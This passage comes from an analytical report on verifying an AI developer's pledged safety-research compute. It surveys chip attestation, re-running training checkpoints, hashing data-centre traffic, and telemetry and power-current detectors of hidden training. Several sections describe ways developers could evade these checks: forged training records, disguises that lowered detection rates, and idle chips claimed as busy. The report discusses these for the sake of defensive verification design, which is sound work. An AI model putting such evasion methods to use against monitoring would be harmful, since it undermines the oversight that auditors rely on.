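Even the data might not show whether a job is safety research. A safety team might run a job to reduce a model's false answers, and a product team could run exactly the same job because customers want accuracy. The two sets of attestation reports would differ only in details such as the time, the random numbers and perhaps the chips. Deciding whether the hours count as safety research would still require the kind of review that a sampled job gets. Ruling out pointless repeats of earlier experiments would require it too, because they would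 produce equally good reports.

### Old chips, missing chips and slower machines

NVIDIA accelerators older than the H100 can't provide this evidence, and even the H100 couldn't fully do so at first. NVIDIA published the early-access version of Nertney's paper on 25 July 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced its pledge, and advised customers to use the software only with sample data and code. The general release came in February 2024. If the Superalignment team was working on OpenAI's oldest hardware, attestation would have come too late for most or all of its jobs. A fleet with chips from several manufacturers would also need a separate procedure for each.

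Attestation is better at proving that a developer has certain chips than that it has no others. If the hypothetical developer attests 90,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, the auditor knows only that it has at least 90,000. The developer could switch off the other 10,000 whenever the auditor sends a random number, or run them in a building the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor still needs invoices, inspections and suppliers' records to find the total used to calculate the percentage.

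Partial coverage matters less for safety jobs. If unattested hours count as non-safety, the developer has to attest only the jobs it claims as safety research, and it can schedule them on newer chips. The safety team might then have to wait longer for suitable machines. During a transition, the auditor could accept unattested safety jobs on old chips, but report their hours separately and sample those jobs more heavily.

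Protecting only the hours claimed as safety research would also reduce the loss of performance. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with protection on, but in its own tests on B300 servers, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and their length. If protection reduced throughput by 5% across the invented fleet, the developer would lose 10.8 million accelerator-hours' worth of work a quarter, more than half of the 20 million hours it claims as safety research. If it protected only those 20 million hours, it would lose about 1 million.

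NVIDIA tested inference, and other work may slow down by a different amount. On the H100, protection doesn't affect the speed of arithmetic or of the accelerator's own memory, but encryption limits transfers to and from the CPU to about 4 gigabytes a second. Interpretability jobs that copy large amounts of a model's internal activity out of the accelerator would probably slow down more than most. The developer would then get credit for more reserved hours for the same research.

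### When the developer holds the machines

A developer that owns its data centre can open the servers, and NVIDIA's protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some of the protections in trusted execution environments. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security as mixed at best. They cite a report by Intel that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies, though they note that some companies have improved.

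Updates can fix some firmware flaws, but hardware flaws usually last as long as the chip. Replacing 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. A company is very unlikely to spend that much to make its reported share of computing power for safety research more credible. The auditor would probably have to stop relying on the affected chips' reports and go back to job records and inspections, or use methods that don't require trusting the developer's chips.

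How much this matters depends on who might attack. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-funded groups and states, and expects companies mostly to look for software weaknesses, which existing techniques can largely address. The recommended standard is tamper evidence, which means that an attack may succeed but leaves traces an inspector can find. *Technical Options* suggests that software in trusted execution environments may be secure enough for domestic regulation, since a company would find it difficult to hide a major effort to break it. Seals and cameras on the servers would make such an effort even harder to hide. If a developer rents its servers, their owner controls physical access, so the developer would also need the owner's help to tamper with them physically.

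The meter limits what a developer could gain from breaking into individual chips. A stolen key belongs to one accelerator, for which the developer can claim at most 2,160 hours in the quarter. To add one percentage point to its safety share with invented hours, the developer would have to compromise about 1,000 accelerators. A flaw in software that all the chips share would be much more serious, because the developer could exploit it across the whole fleet. But labeling product work as safety research would be much easier than any attack on the hardware, and the attestation reports for that work would all be genuine.

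## Checking declared work by re-running it and by measuring the hardware

An auditor who can't rely on keys inside the developer's chips can repeat part of a job on other machines and see whether the results match. The auditor can also measure the electricity and network traffic of the machines that supposedly did the work. Researchers have developed these methods mainly for treaties, so most of their tests are designed to detect hidden work. Some of the methods are much better than others at detecting when a developer claims safety work it didn't do.

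### Snapshots, training records and spot checks

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a batch of data. The weights at any moment therefore depend on everything the training has done so far, which makes them a good fingerprint of a training job.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip's firmware occasionally interrupt the work at random moments to copy the weights in the chip's memory. The firmware hashes the copy and stores the hash where the developer can't change it, while the developer keeps the copy. In the paper's worked example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, the example safety job of 31 December, which held 512 accelerators for 36 hours, would leave about 77 snapshots,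 while a one-hour job on eight accelerators would usually leave none.

The developer also keeps a record of every training run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). If the auditor finds a snapshot, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.

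Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original. The auditor instead picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps in between with the recorded data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If *W* is the later checkpoint in the record and *W*′ is the auditor's version, the segment passes when

‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε

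The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. Shavit adapted this check from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for proving who trained a model.

A dishonest developer may be able to fake the record. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, cite later work in which attackers constructed records that passed the Proof-of-Learning check with less computation than honest training requires. Shavit suggests some partial defences. The developer could generate its random starting weights from a short seed that the auditor can check, so that it can't present the middle of a run as its beginning. It could also commit to its settings and data before training starts. Committing in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during the run.

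Snapshots would help verify a safety pledge because they tie particular chips to a particular job. If the ledger records that 512 accelerators were used on New Year's Day to train a small model to find planted errors, snapshots from those accelerators should contain parts of that model. Shavit's firmware is still a proposal, but an auditor can do the spot checks without it if the developer has kept its checkpoints and data.

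### Compute accounting for a minimum

Scher and Thiergart include this kind of re-running in their compute accounting, which ends when too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. A safety pledge reverses the test, because the developer has to show enough verified safety hours. Suppose the invented developer promised 2.5% of its fleet for safety research and evaluations, or 5.4 million accelerator-hours a quarter, and claims to have used 6 million. The auditor can then leave up to 600,000 claimed hours unverified, such as those from jobs whose checkpoints no longer exist.

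Scher and Thiergart warn that a declared amount of computing may differ from the amount the chips performed. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. An operator might therefore declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and treaty inspectors would have to check whether the extra operations were recalculations.

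That gap matters less for a pledge in accelerator-hours, because a job that recalculates its results still occupies the chips. Re-running also lets the auditor check the hours. If the ledger lists an hour for a segment that takes 20 minutes to re-run on the same number and type of accelerators, the developer should explain the other 40 minutes. The job may have been waiting for data, or the recorded hour may include time used by other work.

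### Why honest repeats don't match exactly

Two honest repeats of a training run produce increasingly different weights, partly because of rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Real chips keep more digits, but their many processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Each training step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences build up.

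The drift stays small enough over a short segment for the two results to be compared. Nguyen and colleagues divide the distance between the results by the distance the weights moved during the segment. They set the tolerance by re-running segments of a training run of their own. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates at each step, and uses an empirical limit for harmless variation.

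Honest jobs fail if the tolerance is too strict, but a developer could change some of the data without the auditor noticing if it is too loose. The auditor should ideally use the same type of chip and the same software as the developer, since a different machine would probably add to the drift.

### SciCheck and Training Witnesses

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who want to verify one another's models. The scientist publishes the plan for a training run before starting it. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist hashes the checkpoints and posts the combined hash to a public record. A random draw held after the posting decides which segments the verifier will re-run, so the scientist can delete the other checkpoints. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint.

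The chance of catching fabricated segments is calculated the same way as for sampling jobs. If 5% of segments are fabricated, re-running 59 segments gives a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The test covered 2,700 runs of three kinds of small network, some honest and some with tampered training, false data labels or invented results. SciCheck wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of the honest runs, depending on the network. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dishonest runs it caught with the share of its rejections that were correct, was between 0.91 and 0.98. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from statistics about each training step, without re-running anything. That worked against strong tampering, but it couldn't separate honest runs from invented ones that copied genuine statistics.

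The networks used to test SciCheck had at most 500,000 weights, thousands of times fewer than a current language model. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier trained its own copy for comparison. This would be impractical for a job of 800,000 accelerator-hours. An auditor of large jobs would have to rely on the spot checks alone, which accounted for most of SciCheck's accuracy, and find another way to set the tolerance.

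*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that leaves more of the work to the developer. At every training step, the software reduces the weights to a much shorter list of numbers, hashes it, and adds the hash to a signed chain. It also occasionally replays a randomly chosen step. Someone who tampers with the weights without changing the short list has to alter many weights at once, which makes the replays more likely to detect the tampering. With access to the model and its training data, an auditor could also use the chain to check whether particular examples were used in training, such as the planted errors in the oversight experiment.

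Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It slowed the largest run by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version depends on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine, and they assume the developer can't alter or imitate it. A large AI company has many engineers who might manage to do either, so an auditor should treat that assumption with some caution.

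### What it costs to re-run 1%

Re-running 1% of the hypothetical developer's 20 million claimed safety hours takes 200,000 accelerator-hours, which costs $400,000 at the assumed price of two dollars an hour. The work would occupy about 93 accelerators for the whole quarter, which would fit in 12 servers of eight. It would use 0.09% of the fleet's hours, well below the 1% overhead on training costs that Shavit thinks developers would accept much more readily than a 20% one.

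The auditor may need to re-run only 59 segments. If a typical segment takes 64 accelerators one hour, re-running them would use 3,776 accelerator-hours and cost about $7,600. Re-running the full 1% would cover 3,125 such segments, enough to limit fabricated segments to about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Protecting the developer's secrets is likely to be harder than paying for the computing. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides trust and that is not connected to any outside network. The developer first gives the auditor only hashes of its training records. It later loads the real weights, code and data into the cluster. The cluster checks them against the hashes, re-runs the training segments and reports only whether they passed.

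Scher and Thiergart estimate that re-running declared work to verify a treaty is one to five years away, partly because rival states would need machines that both trust not to leak secrets. They say that inspectors with more access need less advanced technology. A company that already lets its auditor read code on its premises could probably do the re-running on a few servers in a locked room.

Even then, very large jobs would be awkward to re-run. The Beam model's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs, so repeating one minute of it on 96 accelerators of the same type would take nearly two hours, assuming the model fitted into their memory. Repeating only the weight updates would leave most of the job's computing unchecked, so an auditor would also have to regenerate some of the text that the model learned from.

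A successful re-run is good evidence that the declared program and data produce the declared result. But a developer could run an experiment once and enter it in the ledger twice, or run it on fewer chips than it claims, so the auditor still needs evidence from the machines to count the hours.

### Hashing the traffic at the edge of the data centre

Network traffic can also link declared jobs to a building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that hashes all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The developer keeps the data, the auditor gets only the hashes, and both sides record when each hash arrives.

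Later the auditor picks some of the hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data and the details of the job behind it to a secure facility. Staff there can check that the data has the right hash, then repeat the job to see whether the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs. If the developer misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting this, however much traffic there was.

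The design tries to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. The hashes travel to the auditor through optical fibre. A passive splitter gives the developer a copy of the light, so the developer can confirm that only the hashes are leaving. The device also rewrites unused parts of the network messages and evens out their timing, because an operator could hide information in either.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave re-running jobs to other researchers and don't assess whether a declared job complies with any rule. Their method catches hidden work only indirectly, by making it hard to get the results out of the building.

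The most useful comparison for checking a safety pledge may be between a job's label and the data entering and leaving the cluster. Evaluating a model and serving it to customers are both inference, so they can look much the same on the chips. But an evaluation typically takes in a set of questions and produces a report, while serving customers involves a steady stream of outside requests. If a developer claimed that a cluster spent the month on safety evaluations when it had sent answers to a million customers, the traffic records would show that the claim was false. Research may move very little data in or out. A month-long interpretability job might import a model and export a few charts, and the traffic records would not show what the chips did in between.

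### Telling training from inference with chip telemetry

Accelerators report readings such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, disguised training, inference, and other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari then fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify stretches of about 30 seconds as training or not.

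The forest was right on 98.2% of runs outside its fitting data. One reason is that training does about three times as much computing per token as inference. Both run the model forwards, but training then also works backwards to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes twice as much computing as the forward step.

It also labelled 3.06% of the stretches without training as training. At that rate, about 3.1 million of the invented developer's 100 million hours of customer service would be mislabelled as training, equal to about half of its 6 million hours of safety research and evaluations. The method could flag a large job declared under the wrong label, but the auditor shouldn't use it to calculate the safety share.

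Disguising the training lowered the detection rate. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then refitted the forest with examples of them. The forest detected every disguise it had examples of, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest new ones, which they designed using knowledge of how it worked. The developer's own software normally reads the counters and could report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need tamper-resistant counters and signed readings.

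### Measuring the current from outside

Auditors can avoid that problem by using their own instrument. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models in training and inference, and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU.

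The detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the data used to fit it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw while the GPU updated the weights, a step limited by memory speed.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each against a detector given examples of only the other three. The detectors caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and, depending on the model, 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to check for the drop in power raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so hiding a large run this way would be expensive.

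In both studies, the detectors needed examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. The auditor records the current only during declared work, and the monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current differs from that reference. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, using a model with 168 million weights. The declared work was inference and idle time. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Running continuously, it detected all 188 test episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

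That false-alarm rate comes from a test in which the GPU was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours and did inference for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarm during inference, but so short a test can't rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 accelerators would mean about 11,000 an hour in total. Kimpson didn't test a probe that covers several GPUs, which a large data centre would probably need.

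The reference is also a weak point. When Kimpson left a declared workload out of it, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, so an auditor would know something was wrong. But when the reference contained some training, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarms on the declared work, so an auditor who looked only at the alarms would have thought everything was fine.

Kimpson's remedy is for the auditor to control the recording and later test the monitor with known training jobs. Some of these jobs should look as much like the declared work as possible, since a damaged monitor may still catch obvious training. The recording should also cover several days. In one check, a monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of inference on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

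### How much work a power meter can miss

The current can suggest what kind of work a GPU did, but it is a poor measure of how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most undeclared work that could escape notice if the auditor knew only the total energy use and the number format of the declared work. That maximum depends on how much the energy used per operation can vary. On NVIDIA's A100, changing the number format alone could make an operation use 13.5 times as much energy.

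Let *D* be the number of declared operations, *u* the uncertainty in the energy each one uses, *v* the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for other things, and *c* the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. As far as energy is concerned, the most hidden work that the meter can't rule out is

(*D* × *u* + *v*) / *c*

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The worst case came when the declared work used 42% of the chip's capacity. The first term then allowed hidden work equal to 90% of capacity, and the second allowed another 26%, for a total of 116%. The total can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes twice as fast.

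That is an upper limit, and real operators may not be able to reach it. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues did hide work equal to 41% of capacity from the meter. They also calculated how much the limit would fall with more information.

| What the auditor knows, besides the total energy | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of that work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
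| Also that any hidden work is one of two kinds of language-model computation they measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was active throughout | 5.9% |

Re-running helps this much only if the auditor knows the developer's clock speed, which no method now in use can confirm from outside. All the figures come from A100s, so newer chips may behave differently.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work ran, and they say that a power meter can't confirm this by itself. But an auditor checking a safety pledge wants to know whether it ran. The energy use expected from a declared experiment could also come from a smaller amount of more energy-intensive work. This ambiguity matters less when the pledge is measured in accelerator-hours, since the auditor then mainly needs to know when the chips were busy and which job was using them.

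### Which false safety claims these methods could catch

The three detection studies separated training from inference, or from any other declared work, and some also identified idle or non-AI work. None tested whether an instrument can tell safety training from other training. Shavit gives a reason to doubt that hardware measurements could make that distinction. He writes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

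The data a chip processes can affect its power draw. In the A100 tests, changing the numbers the chip multiplied from one extreme to the other nearly doubled the energy per operation. But switching between two sets of ordinary text, such as refusals and coding examples, probably makes a much smaller difference. Even if a detector could recognise one safety dataset, it couldn't be relied on to recognise other safety research.

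The instruments are better at catching idle chips that the developer declares as busy. Idle A100s drew between 63 and 96 watts in Kimpson and colleagues' tests, while a busy one can draw 400. When their reference contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle, so idling is easy to tell apart from generating text.

Suppose the invented developer left 15,000 accelerators idle for the whole quarter and claimed they were running safety jobs. If an idle accelerator draws 80 watts and a busy one 400, the building would have used about 10 gigawatt-hours less than the claim implies. That is only 4% of the fleet's 259 gigawatt-hours, so the auditor might miss the gap on the electricity bill, but a meter on each group of servers would make it obvious. The auditor could also use a few probes and move them without notice, because a developer that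 knew where they were could keep the probed servers busy.

Combining the methods would catch several kinds of false entry, but not all of them.

| False entry in the ledger | Re-running segments | Traffic at the boundary | Telemetry or current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips declared as a safety experiment | Yes, unless the developer has a convincing fake record | Sometimes, if the declared results never left | Yes |
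| Product training declared as a safety evaluation | Yes, if the auditor can link the chips to the job | Sometimes | Usually |
| Customer service declared as a safety evaluation | Yes, if the auditor can link the chips to the job | Usually | No, both are inference |
| Product training declared as safety training, with its real code and data | No | No | No |
| A pointless repeat of an old experiment | Only if the auditor compares it with earlier jobs | No | No |

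The last row includes jobs that do a lot of computing and achieve nothing. Kimpson's recordings contained a training run that discarded every update to its weights, and the monitor flagged all of it, just as it flagged training that kept its updates. A developer could therefore run such a job, call it safety training, and produce a normal current. Re-running it would show that the weights never changed, which would be a good reason to ask what the job was for.

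In the fourth row, the job is real and the developer lies only about its purpose, so detecting the lie requires the kind of review that a sampled job gets.

Measurements might reduce the number of such reviews for repeated safety work, such as monitoring software that runs all year or a set of evaluations run every week. A reviewer could read the code once and decide that it counts, and the auditor could then record the current the hardware draws while running it over several days. As long as later recordings match, the auditor has some evidence that the approved work is still running. A product job that used the same program in the same way would also match, so the reviewer should still check the data and results from time to time.
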